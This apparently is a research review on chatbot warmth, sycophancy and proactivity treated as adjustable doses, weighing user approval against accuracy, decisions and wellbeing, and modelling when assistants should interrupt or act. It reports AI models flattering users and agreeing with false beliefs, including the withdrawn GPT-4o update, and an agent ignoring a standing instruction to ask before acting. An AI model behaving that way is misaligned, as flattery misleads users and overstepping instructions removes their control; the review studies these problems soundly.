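Liking peaks at the middle dose even though more excitement always raises it and more flattery always lowers it. A developer who could only adjust the whole bundle would choose the middle dose and gain 7 points, while one who could adjust each facet separately would choose high excitement with no flattery and gain 10.

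*CompanionSim* also suggests that much of users' dislike comes from particular behaviours. Claiming a relationship with the user consistently made chatbots less likeable and less trusted, while claiming to have a body reduced only users' trust in their competence.

The scale's correlations are weaker evidence of cause than an experiment on each facet would be. Readers may have called a chatbot obsequious because they distrusted it for some other reason. They were also judging flattery aimed at someone else, and people may notice flattery less when it is aimed at them. The researchers dropped their questions about sincerity because the answers fitted poorly with the rest, so the scale can't show whether obsequiousness reduces trust by seeming fake.

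Excitement differed only modestly between the two kinds of chatbot, averaging 3.9 and 3.5 out of 5 in the second study, whereas obsequiousness differed by more than a point and a half. The positive correlation for excitement over this range doesn't mean that people would welcome unlimited enthusiasm, and the "teenage cheerleader" complaint suggests that some wouldn't.

Even so, the most promising explanation seems to be that a trait combines several qualities, one or two of which are unpleasant. This explains why people like a moderate dose, and insincerity could be why flattery in particular offends them.

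### Why low doses put people off

Very low doses can feel like a rebuff. In the four-week trial, participants who said goodbye to the coldest model were several times as likely to feel worse afterwards as those at the other doses, perhaps because it replied formally to a friendly gesture. The effect probably involved only about 25 people, and most who said goodbye to the coldest model didn't feel worse. *CompanionSim* supports this interpretation, because chatbots that invalidated what people said became less likeable and less trusted.

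Users may dislike cold models partly because they don't expect them, since most chatbots are fairly friendly. Participants in the trial found the colder models more engaging as the weeks passed, which would be less likely if coldness itself were the only problem.

A cold chatbot can also seem less capable, though its coldness may not be the reason. In the travel experiment, people rated the low version as less intelligent than the medium one, although both ran on the same model and slightly more people finished the task with the low version. But the low version had instructions to be careless and anxious as well as unfriendly, and carelessness or anxiety could make a travel planner look less capable. Its itineraries may also have been worse, since the researchers measured whether people finished them but not how good they were. In the four-week trial, the cold models seemed about as helpful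 as the warm ones.

### Separating the explanations

The most useful experiment would vary excitement and flattery separately. Researchers could combine three levels of each to make nine versions of a chatbot, while keeping the advice, the length of the replies and their coherence the same. If users' liking fell only as flattery increased, developers could stop adjusting warmth as a single quantity. If liking fell as either one increased, the more likely cause would be too much emotion in general.

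*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar structure. Some participants talked to chatbots that varied in warmth and competence, and others talked to chatbots that varied in two kinds of empathy. Each person had 18 interactions, two with each combination of traits, and rated how trustworthy, human-like, useful and frustrating the chatbot was, among other qualities. Varying warmth and competence separately would also help explain why users dislike the low end, because it would test whether people mind a chatbot that is cold but careful.

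To test the other explanations, researchers could start from a high-dose version that people dislike and change one thing about it:

| Explanation | Change to the high-dose version |
|---|---|
| Incoherence | Match its coherence to the middle dose |
| Too much for a machine | Remove claims of feelings, relationships and experience |
| Insincerity | Keep the same amount of praise, but give it only to good ideas |
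| Style in the way | Put the answer first and match the length of the middle dose |
| One unpleasant ingredient | Remove the flattery and keep the enthusiasm |

The change that restored the most liking would point to the main cause. But the explanations are compatible, so several changes might each restore some of it, and detecting these smaller effects would take a large experiment. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the high dose lowers liking by 5 points. Researchers would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that recovers half of the loss.

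## Whether the most appealing dose serves users best

Working out why people dislike extreme doses helps a developer build a model that they like more, but not necessarily one that is better for them. The appeal optimum, the dose that users like most, may differ from the benefit optimum, the dose from which they gain most by some other standard. The argument that the two differ has four premises:

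1. Developers tune models to short-term approval, such as ratings of single replies.
2. Approval is highest at a particular dose, so tuning pulls models towards it.
3. Benefit follows a different curve.
4. Users don't make up the difference themselves, for example by discounting flattery, checking answers or switching to another model.

If all four are true, developers will settle on a dose that serves users worse than another dose they could have set.

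### What counts as benefit

Besides accurate beliefs, better decisions and wellbeing, the benefits to users could include better relationships with other people. Another standard is what users would want from a chatbot after thinking about it.

These standards can favour different doses. Suppose someone plans to put their savings into a café, and the plan has a serious flaw. A very encouraging reply would please them but leave them believing the plan is sound, which might lead to a bad investment. A blunt reply would correct that belief but might upset them or make them switch to a chatbot that agrees with them.

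Users' considered wishes, which may seem the fairest standard because they come from users themselves, can conflict with what users choose in the moment. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people asked what they want from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 228 people what support they would want with a personal problem. People wanted care and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical advice about equally from both. By this standard, a very validating chatbot provides something people say they would rather get from someone close to them.

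### Why a steady harm lowers the best dose

Let A(x) be the appeal of a model at dose x, and H(x) the harm it does. A weight w states how many points of appeal one point of harm cancels. The overall value of a dose is then:

V(x) = A(x) − w × H(x)

Appeal is nearly flat around the most appealing dose, so lowering the dose very slightly from there reduces appeal very little. If harm rises steadily with the dose, the same change also reduces harm. The best overall dose is then lower than the most appealing one, however small the harm or the weight given to it.

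The quadratic from the earlier invented example, A(x) = 69 + 3.8x − 6x², peaks at 0.32. For harm, we can borrow a figure from the automated tests by Kirk and colleagues, in which sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. That is an average rise of 17.2 points per unit. If each point of harm has a weight of 0.2, five extra points of sycophancy cancel one point of appeal. Leaving out a constant that doesn't affect the peak, the overall value is:

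V(x) = 69 + 3.8x − 6x² − 0.2 × 17.2x = 69 + 0.36x − 6x²

This peaks at 0.36/12, or 0.03. Moving from 0.32 to 0.03 costs about half a point of appeal and avoids about five points of sycophancy. Other weights give other answers:

| Weight of each harm point | Best dose | Appeal lost | Sycophancy avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.4 | −0.26 | 2.0 | 9.9 |

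The weight is a judgment about how much sycophancy matters, so a trial cannot measure it. The size of the shift also depends on how sharply the appeal curve bends. With the cubic from the earlier example, which bends more sharply at its peak, a weight of 0.2 moves the best dose only from 0.44 to 0.29. The direction of the shift is therefore much more certain than its size. The harm figure is rough too, because it comes from joining two endpoints outside the range used in the main trials, and it relies on a benchmark score for sycophancy, which measures the model's behaviour rather than the effect on users.

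The best dose could also be higher than the most appealing one. This would be true if more warmth made people more willing to accept corrections or ask for help, and this benefit outweighed any harm. If appeal were still rising at the top of the operating range, a small harm might not justify a lower dose.

The dose had no detectable effect on wellbeing in the four-week trial. If the benefit curve is flat, every dose is equally good for wellbeing, and developers have to choose by weighing other drawbacks. A developer who sees none could reasonably choose the most appealing dose. One who worries about sycophancy, or about users' attachment growing while their liking fades, would choose a lower dose.

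### How OpenAI tuned GPT-4o to approval

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 is unusually detailed evidence of tuning to approval. The update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

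The model had generally done well in automated tests and user tests, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The only negative evidence was that some expert testers had doubts. OpenAI launched the model anyway, and later said this was the wrong decision. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong, so it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

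In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with traits that people tire of. It would do less about false beliefs, because someone who never discovers an error can stay satisfied indefinitely. A few days later, OpenAI made a more relevant promise, that problems with a model's personality or reliability could block a launch even if user tests looked good.

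The episode shows that a developer chose a dose based on short-term approval. It is weaker evidence that the most appealing dose differs from the most beneficial one, because the update may have exceeded both. Many users complained once everyone had the new model, and OpenAI hasn't published measurements showing whether most people liked it less.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how this kind of tuning can increase sycophancy. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, includes the preference training described earlier.) Training shifts a model towards the highest-scoring replies among those it can already write, so sycophancy increases if it is more common in the top-scoring replies than in the model's replies overall. Suppose a model wrongly agrees with mistaken users in 30% of its replies, but in 45% of its top-scoring ones. Stronger training will raise the rate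 above 30%, even though most of the top-scoring replies are honest. The researchers measured this imbalance in a range of models and datasets, and found that it predicted whether training would increase or reduce sycophancy.

However, commercial models don't seem to be growing steadily more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend. Developers could still be tuning for approval, since a developer who has already reached the most appealing level of sycophancy has no reason to increase it.

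### Approval at different levels of sycophancy

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their system prompts. The objective version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. The baseline had no special instructions. The soft-sycophantic version was supportive and criticised gently, and the hard-sycophantic version put agreement before accuracy.

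The researchers gave each version an ordinary knowledge test, then a test in which a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. Two hundred people also discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, with one of the versions and rated that version on five-point scales. In a separate study, 198 people used one of the versions to improve two emails.

| Measure | Objective | Baseline | Soft | Hard |
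|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Respect, compared with objective | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction, compared with objective | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Average gain in email quality (0–5 scale) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The 8.7% isn't surprising, because the hard version's prompt told it to give way. Comparing the objective version with the baseline is more informative. The baseline was 22 points less accurate under pressure, but people found it clearly more respectful, satisfying and trustworthy. Making the model more sycophantic than the baseline reduced accuracy further, with no detectable gain in approval. On this evidence, approval rises with sycophancy until about the level GPT-5.4-mini already has, then flattens.

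This is some of the most direct evidence for a gap, but it has two weaknesses. The study measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so it doesn't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. The prompts may also have changed the model's tone, not just how much it agreed, so people might have been happy with an objective model that disagreed more warmly.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues controlled for tone by giving all their assistants the same instructions on it. A sycophantic assistant affirmed the user's views, a second stayed neutral and a third challenged them. After short conversations with all three, unlabelled and in random order, 500 people chose the one they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best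 and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. This suggests that agreement itself is attractive, although almost half of the participants preferred the neutral or challenging assistant.

The appeal of agreement also has a limit. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people to rate either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to help them feel confident in the way they were leaning. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful (p < 0.01) and less enjoyable (p < 0.05). They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though the evidence was weak (p < 0.10). To give this last question real consequences, the researchers honoured a few participants' choices in a later task.

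These results fit together if approval rises from blunt to ordinary models and then levels off or falls, as it did for relationship-seeking. The premise that approval has a best dose therefore still holds, at least if a plateau counts. Tuning for approval also shouldn't lead to ever more flattering models, which makes the argument less alarming than it may seem.

### Accuracy

The main evidence that warmth reduces accuracy is the 2025 experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which warmth training raised error rates by about 7 percentage points on average. Errors increased most in situations where a friend might also be tempted to soften the truth. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), the final version of the study, reports an increase of 11 points when users stated a false belief with their question and 11.9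 points when they said they were sad.

The researchers ran several checks on whether warmth caused the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on the knowledge test. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so training on these conversations didn't by itself cause the increase in errors. A prompt asking for warmth also raised error rates, though less consistently.

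Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing comparison, a model trained on the same conversations without any change of tone. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations instead of 1,617 and trained three small models on the original replies, on warm versions, or on versions with a tone suited to the topic. Warmth did not add to the loss of accuracy on the three factual tests that both teams used in the same form. Accuracy on these tests fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 points after training on the warm ones.

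Both results may be right. Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters and nearly ten times as much training data. Heavy training on old chatbot conversations could damage small models regardless of tone, whereas lighter training on larger models would make the effect of warmth easier to see. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison only on larger models and noted that small models may be more fragile.

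The retest is also a weak check on the most worrying finding, the increase in agreement with false beliefs. The small models gave non-sycophantic answers to only 4–6% of the sycophancy questions before any training, so warmth could hardly make them worse. In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the models on examples that matched the test topics. Uniform warmth then did little harm to factual accuracy, but scores on a test of honesty under pressure fell in all three models, by 9 to 23 points. With a tone suited to the topic, the changes ranged from an 8-point fall to a 20-point rise. The honesty test had only 125 questions, and warm models did no worse on it than neutral ones in the main experiment, so the finding needs repeating.

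The behaviour that training data pairs with warmth may matter more than warmth itself. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) asked whether this pairing could explain why warmth training also makes models easier to talk into harmful answers. They built training examples in which a disagreeable user gets a warm, calming reply, so the model could learn to be kind without giving in. If this approach works in general, developers could keep most of the warmth and remove much of the harm, and the best dose for users would move back towards the most appealing one.

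Most of these experiments compare only two doses, so they can't show whether harm rises steadily with the dose. Shi and colleagues also tried prompts with four levels of warmth, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on school mathematics fell steadily from 91.5% to 84.6% as warmth increased. But a separate prompt for strong warmth, taken from the earlier study, raised a small Llama model's mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6% while halving its score in medical reasoning. The researchers suspect the detailed prompt happened to help the model reason. A steady rise in harm is a reasonable assumption for some models and tasks, but developers should check it for their own.

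### Decisions and finished work

Wrong answers harm users only if people believe them or act on them. To see how AI advice affects decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann gave about 1,500 US adults ten tasks each from a set of 30, which included investing money, estimating a tax bill and deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made their final decision, either without a chat or after chatting with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

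The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measures. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet compared with not chatting, using it brought the choices of people who leaned opposite ways closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who forecast the result, 82% had expected choices to move apart.

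Agreement between people isn't always a benefit. If one person wants to give the stranger most of the money and another wants to keep it, their choices can reasonably stay different. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the chatbot helped, but it covers only some of the tasks. The conversations also lasted no more than four minutes and were about problems the researchers had chosen. People may respond differently to praise for a business or relationship they have put years into.

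More importantly, this result comes from comparing a chatbot with no chatbot, but a developer has to choose between doses. The comparison between doses favours less sycophancy. The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and it brought choices together less than the ordinary one did. But it didn't push them further apart than no chat did (p = 0.34), so a chatbot can help people on balance even at a dose above the best one. The experiment can't show whether a lower dose would have helped more, because it didn't include a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one.

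The email study by Naveed and Fain did include a less sycophantic version. People who used this objective version added about 15 words to their emails, compared with about 7 for the soft-sycophantic version, but an automated grader's scores for the final drafts did not differ significantly. The 95% confidence interval for the objective version's advantage over the baseline ran from −0.13 to 0.18 points. Emails improved by only about 0.3 points on average, so the study could have missed an advantage half that size. The emails were also short complaints about headphones and a noisy neighbour, so users had few mistaken beliefs for a chatbot to endorse.

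For decisions and written work, these studies only partly support the premise that benefit and appeal follow separate dose curves. Extra sycophancy seems to make advice less useful, but participants did not make detectably better choices or write detectably better emails when sycophancy was below the ordinary dose.

### Relationships with other people

A chatbot that gives good advice could still make other people seem disappointing. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant, then asked them what discussing it with someone close would be like. Those who had talked to the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to feel understood (0.18 standard deviations more, p = 0.03) and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough.

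The team then followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic assistant felt increasingly understood by it, and became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They didn't spend less time with others, but they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives, giving an average rating of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among people with the neutral assistant. Satisfaction fell as the gap grew between how well people felt understood by other humans and by the AI, so the researchers suggest that friends seemed worse by comparison.

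These effects are small, and the researchers had registered the measure of social satisfaction as exploratory. The result is also hard to reconcile with the four-week trial, where higher doses of relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on loneliness and social connection even though the vector raised sycophancy. But the outcomes differed, since people can find conversations less satisfying without becoming lonelier, and half of the participants in the four-week trial discussed policy instead of their own problems. Harm to relationships is plausible but not yet well established.

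### Whether users correct the gap themselves

Users could protect themselves by checking what a chatbot tells them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested this in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a warm or neutral chatbot. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

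Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on the people themselves, including how much they already trusted chatbots. Some checked regardless of what the chatbot said, and others never did. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm, though its warmth didn't drive their decision to check. Consulting another AI predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web searches didn't. The experiment used only six questions, so it can't show how large the effect of warmth would be in everyday use.

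In a second experiment, by contrast, warmth on its own made an assistant less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, had 407 people decide whether to approve a budget that experts recommended for a fictional flood barrier. The assistant then argued against the experts in either a warm or a neutral tone. Warmth lowered persuasiveness but didn't detectably change people's decisions. With every version of the assistant, most of those who had approved the budget changed their minds.

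The warm assistant in the budget experiment opened by praising the question and added emojis, which may have seemed out of place in a discussion of flood defences. It also argued matters of opinion, so people had no wrong answer to catch. Together, the two experiments give only weak evidence that warmth makes people less critical, but better evidence that many people defer to a chatbot whatever its tone. Those people would often miss the extra errors of a less accurate model.

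Users could also learn to discount flattery. Suppose a chatbot rates every plan two points too high on a ten-point scale. Someone who knows this can subtract two points and recover a fair rating. If a new version rates plans four points too high, that person will be off by two points until they notice the change. Conlon and Schwardmann propose such a model to explain why ordinary sycophancy did little damage in their experiment while an increase weakened the benefit. The model fits their finding that advice brought choices closer together among people who used AI at least weekly than among others (p = 0.02). Frequent users may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that they had learned to discount.

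Users can discount a chatbot's praise only when its replies still depend on the facts. If it praises good and bad plans equally, users can't learn from its praise whether a plan is good, however well they understand its habits. The hard-sycophantic version in Naveed and Fain's study came close to this when users pushed back.

Finally, users could switch to a better model. But if they chose as people did in these studies, they would avoid both excessively flattering assistants and the most accurate one. Competition for users therefore probably keeps sycophancy moderate, but above the level that is best for accuracy.

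The premise that users don't correct for the gap is therefore too strong, since they seem to correct for part of it. The premises about developers and approval are stronger, while the one about benefit depends on the standard used to judge benefit. A developer who cares about accuracy when users are mistaken or upset has good reason to try doses of warmth and agreement somewhat below the most appealing one. For a tool that only helps people polish emails, no one has yet shown that the most appealing dose leaves users worse off.

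## Proactivity as a dose of initiative

Proactivity is harder to grade than warmth. A grader can judge warmth by reading the reply, but proactivity also depends on what the user was doing when the assistant spoke and whether they needed anything. It has at least four parts: how often the assistant speaks first, when it does so, how relevant the offer is, and whether it makes a suggestion or acts on its own.

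Two assistants can match on frequency and differ in everything else. Suppose each speaks first four times a day to someone writing a report:

| Part | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Four times a day | Four times a day |
| Timing | When the user finishes a section | In the middle of a sentence |
| Relevance | Three of the four offers concern the report | One of the four does |
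| Suggests or acts | Shows a corrected table and asks whether to use it | Replaces the table, then tells the user |

B would probably be much more annoying, but a developer who only counted messages would record the same dose for both.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) divides proactivity into five design choices: whether the help concerns the current task, how far ahead the assistant looks, what prompts it to look for useful work, when it does the work, and how far it goes without approval. Frequency isn't one of the five and largely follows from them.

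The parts also vary separately in practice. Oh and colleagues ran 23 combinations of models and agent software through simulated scenarios lasting seven to ten days. An agent's success at useful work correlated only weakly (0.34) with how often it went exactly as far as the user wanted. Claude Opus 5 did the most useful work but matched the user's preference for how far to go only 52.4% of the time. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning for the main tests, and newer models may do better.

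When people can control the two separately, those who want an attentive assistant don't necessarily want a talkative one. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) gave 16 people an assistant that followed their screen, speech and mouse while they explored a public dataset. Of the nine who left all three channels on, five let the assistant help directly, three wanted it to ask first, and one wanted it to stay silent. Some participants also mistook the assistant's silence for a delay until they saw a log of when it had decided not to speak.

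### Experiments with graded levels

The best experiment on graded proactivity comes from Du, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Proactive Interactions for In-Vehicle Conversational Assistants Utilizing Large Language Models*. Forty people sat in a parked car in front of a curved screen and talked to an assistant at five levels of proactivity, in random order. They rated each level from 1 to 7.

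| Level | Example with the air conditioning | Helpful | Appropriate | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turns it on when told to | 3.76 | 4.55 | 4.17 |
| 2 | The driver says they are hot, and it asks whether to turn it on | 4.93 | 4.75 | 5.07 |
| 3 | The driver says they are hot, and it says it will turn it on and checks the temperature | 5.45 | 5.00 | 5.74 |
| 4 | Offers, unprompted, to set the driver's usual temperature | 5.98 | 5.92 | 6.19 |
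| 5 | Sets the usual temperature unprompted and tells the driver | 5.47 | 4.88 | 4.28 |

The ratings form an inverted U, rising to level 4 and then falling, as the team had predicted. But the levels don't follow a single scale, because the assistant acts more freely at level 3 than at level 4. Levels 2 to 5 are easier to interpret as combinations of two choices: how much the assistant anticipates, and whether it asks or acts. Acting instead of asking raised helpfulness by 0.52 points when the assistant anticipated little, and lowered it by 0.51 when the assistant anticipated a lot. People may welcome action when they have just complained of the heat and dislike it when they have said nothing. The fall at level 5 is therefore better evidence that an assistant should ask before acting unprompted than that it should take less initiative overall.

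The expressed dose didn't always match the setting either. In the team's separate tests of the prompts, about 18% of conversations set to level 5 expressed level 4. If this also happened in the car, the real gap between the two levels is probably larger than the ratings suggest.

The closest evidence on how often an assistant should take initiative is a ranking exercise in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026). Xie and Qi designed an assistant that helps people find new topics when their social media feed becomes repetitive, and showed 12 people cards describing three versions of it. The reactive version commented on the feed only on request, the moderate one after several minutes of browsing, and the eager one after every refresh or long scroll. Nine people ranked the moderate version first. They saw little point in the reactive version, and one said the eager version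 would feel "like someone looking over my shoulder". But the participants were judging descriptions, and they had just used a prototype of the moderate version, which may have made them favor it.

Earlier experiments with robots had conflicting results. *The New Social Image* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) reports that people in one experiment favoured a robot with medium proactivity over a highly proactive one, while people in another preferred more proactive robots because they seemed energetic and upbeat.

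No experiment seems to have varied how often an assistant speaks over three or more levels while keeping its timing, relevance and autonomy the same, so the dose-response curve for frequency is probably still unknown.

Xie and Qi compared an assistant that speaks first with one that waits. In their main study, 14 people used an assistant that offered to comment on their feed after about 20 posts, then gave them options to click. Another 14 had a chat window with the same underlying model, which waited for them to type. People explored 7.4 categories of content on average when the assistant spoke first and 4.1 when it waited. The first group also rated their assistant's level of initiative as more acceptable (5.61 out of 7, against 4.18).

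Participants rated their sense of control at 5.14 when the assistant spoke first and 4.89 when it waited, so speaking first caused no detectable loss of perceived control (p = 0.51). But the groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about half a point to a gain of one point. The clickable options may also explain much of the benefit of speaking first, since the waiting assistant didn't have them.

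### Pauses and interruptions

Timing has better evidence than frequency. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested an assistant that offered to improve professional programmers' code during five days of their ordinary work. It made 229 offers at three kinds of moment:

| Moment | Offers | Programmer opened the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| After saving a finished piece of work to the project ("committing" it) | 155 | 52% |
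| After giving the AI an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% |
| After rejecting an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% |

Programmers actively dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a rejected edit, and one said these offers felt "like advertisement". The researchers conclude that people are more receptive at natural pauses than in the middle of a task. This is plausible, but the offers differed in more than timing, because someone who has just rejected the AI's work has a fresh reason to doubt its next idea. The usage data also came from only 18 computers, and only 8 of them were still active on the fifth day.

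*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) reports a similar pattern from 398 unprompted offers to programmers. The programmers engaged with 53.3% of the offers, ignored 34.7% and found 12.1% disruptive. Offers made between subtasks worked best.

Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, isolated timing more carefully. In their experiment, 32 people answered difficult knowledge questions while sensors recorded their mouse movements and the electrical activity of their skin. An assistant offered explanations when these signals suggested someone was struggling, at deliberately mismatched moments, or at random. Each person tried all three. Well-timed help raised accuracy from 41% to 62% and cut the share of needs the assistant missed from 50.9% to 22.9%. Deliberately bad timing is an easy standard to beat, but the experiment at least measured a benefit and not just whether people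 clicked.

People may even prefer flawed help at a good time to correct help at a bad time. Oh and colleagues showed scenarios to 30 people, who accepted correct help that competed with their current work only 26.7% of the time. They accepted help prepared while they were away 97.8% of the time, even when it needed correcting. The situations were imagined, and people might be less patient with real mistakes.

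### When to make an offer

An assistant can make two errors: missing a chance to help and interrupting someone who doesn't need help. Speaking less often reduces unwanted interruptions but increases missed chances. For a single offer, a simple rule compares the expected cost of each error. The assistant should speak if:

probability of need × value of help > (1 − probability of need) × cost of interruption

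The left side is the expected loss from staying silent, and the right side is the expected loss from speaking. If V is the value of help and C is the harm from a needless interruption, the assistant should speak when the probability of need is above C/(C + V).

Suppose help with a bug saves a programmer 6 minutes, and a needless interruption wastes 4 minutes in the middle of a task but only 1 minute at a pause. The assistant should then speak only if the chance that the programmer needs help is above 4/10, or 40%, mid-task, and above 1/7, or about 14%, at a pause. If it estimates a 30% chance that the programmer is stuck, speaking would save an average of 1.8 minutes and waste an average of 2.8 minutes mid-task or 0.7 minutes at a pause, so it should stay silent mid-task and speak at a pause.

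The best frequency follows from applying this rule to every opportunity. Imagine a day with 40 opportunities to speak, in 10 of which the programmer needs help. An accurate assistant can pick out 10 moments that include 8 of the needs, leaving 2 needs among the other 30. A less accurate one can only divide the day into 20 moments with a 30% chance of need and 20 with a 20% chance. If each follows the rule, the results are:

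| Assistant | Timing | Offers | Missed needs | Unwanted interruptions | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Mid-task | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Accurate | At pauses | 10 | 2 | 2 | 46 |
| Less accurate | Mid-task | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Less accurate | At pauses | 40 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The same programmer with the same needs is best served by 0, 10 or 40 offers, depending on the assistant's accuracy and timing. People surveyed about how many offers they want a day will therefore give answers that apply only to the assistant they have in mind. A better model or better timing can change the best frequency even if the user's taste stays the same.

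The rule can also be applied to the results from Kuo and colleagues. If opening a suggestion meant that the programmer needed it, offering help after a commit would be worthwhile as long as the harm from an interruption was less than about 1.1 times the benefit of help. After a rejected edit, the limit would be about 0.45 times the benefit. But opening a suggestion is weak evidence of need, since people also open suggestions out of curiosity.

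Developers often have to guess these quantities. The assistant in *Need Help?* (2024) made a suggestion after a programmer had been idle for 5 seconds, with at least 20 seconds between suggestions, and responded immediately if the code produced an error. The researchers based both intervals on a pilot with four people. *PRISM* (2026) describes a more explicit method, which estimates the probability that a user needs help and the probability that they will accept it. The method weighs these probabilities against how harmful each of the two errors would be, and uses longer reasoning only when the decision is close.

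The simple rule ignores the value of waiting, which *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats as part of the decision. At a pause with a 30% chance of need, speaking now is worth 1.1 minutes on average (1.8 − 0.7). If waiting a minute would reveal whether the programmer is stuck, and help would then still save 5 minutes, waiting is worth 1.5 minutes on average (30% of 5).

The rule also treats each offer as independent, although a bad one can affect how people receive the next. Participants in the study by Oh and colleagues read about an agent over a simulated week and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points after the agent overstepped or otherwise misjudged how far the user wanted it to go, even though its work was correct. It rose by only 1.27 points when the agent returned to the user's preferred level. In one scenario, the agent had ignored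 a standing instruction to ask first, so part of the fall may reflect disobedience more than excessive initiative. Still, the 30 unwanted interruptions in the table's last row would probably do more harm than 30 lost minutes, because the programmer would start ignoring the assistant.

### Suggesting or acting

The same arithmetic applies to whether an assistant should suggest or act. Suppose acting saves the user 6 minutes if the assistant is right and wastes 10 if it is wrong, because the user has to notice the change and undo it. Suggesting saves 5 minutes if the assistant is right, since the user has to read and approve the suggestion, and wastes 1 if it is wrong. The assistant should then stay silent when its probability of being right is below about 17%, suggest between 17% and 90%, and act only above 90%.

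Asking can also burden users. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), 33 people with programming experience each worked with one of three coding agents. The agent trained to ask questions asked them much more often than the others (98% against 35%). People found its questions more helpful, but it also asked more questions that took effort to answer. One of Khan's participants chose direct help because approving every offer would become "tedious and annoying".

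The balance can change within minutes as the user learns. In *Proactive VA* (Zhao, Shu and colleagues, 2025), 10 people used an assistant for exploring complex data, with a slider that set how long it waited before helping. Six cut the wait from 3 seconds to 1, three of them early in the session and three midway. One later returned to 3 seconds after finding a clear strategy. This fits the rule, because help is less useful to someone who knows what to do next.

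### Where benefit and appeal may part

Help that saves time can still leave people worse off if it stops them from trying for themselves. Suppose working out a bug alone would teach the programmer something that saves 4 minutes later. Help is then worth 2 minutes instead of 6, and the probability needed to justify an offer at a pause rises from 14% to 33%. The less accurate assistant in the example should therefore make no offers instead of 40, although the programmer might still enjoy the quick answers.

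Some users seem aware of this risk. In the study by Khan and colleagues, seven people chose direct help in the end, four wanted the assistant to ask first, two chose silence, and three said it depended. One of the four who wanted it to ask first hoped to "continue thinking for myself". Ghosh and colleagues found a similar concern among 50 people who watched videos of team meetings that included an AI. Participants generally expected more ownership of the work, and more meaning and satisfaction in the job, when the AI was less proactive. However, they expected much the same when it was less competent, and few employers or workers would choose an incompetent assistant to get these benefits.

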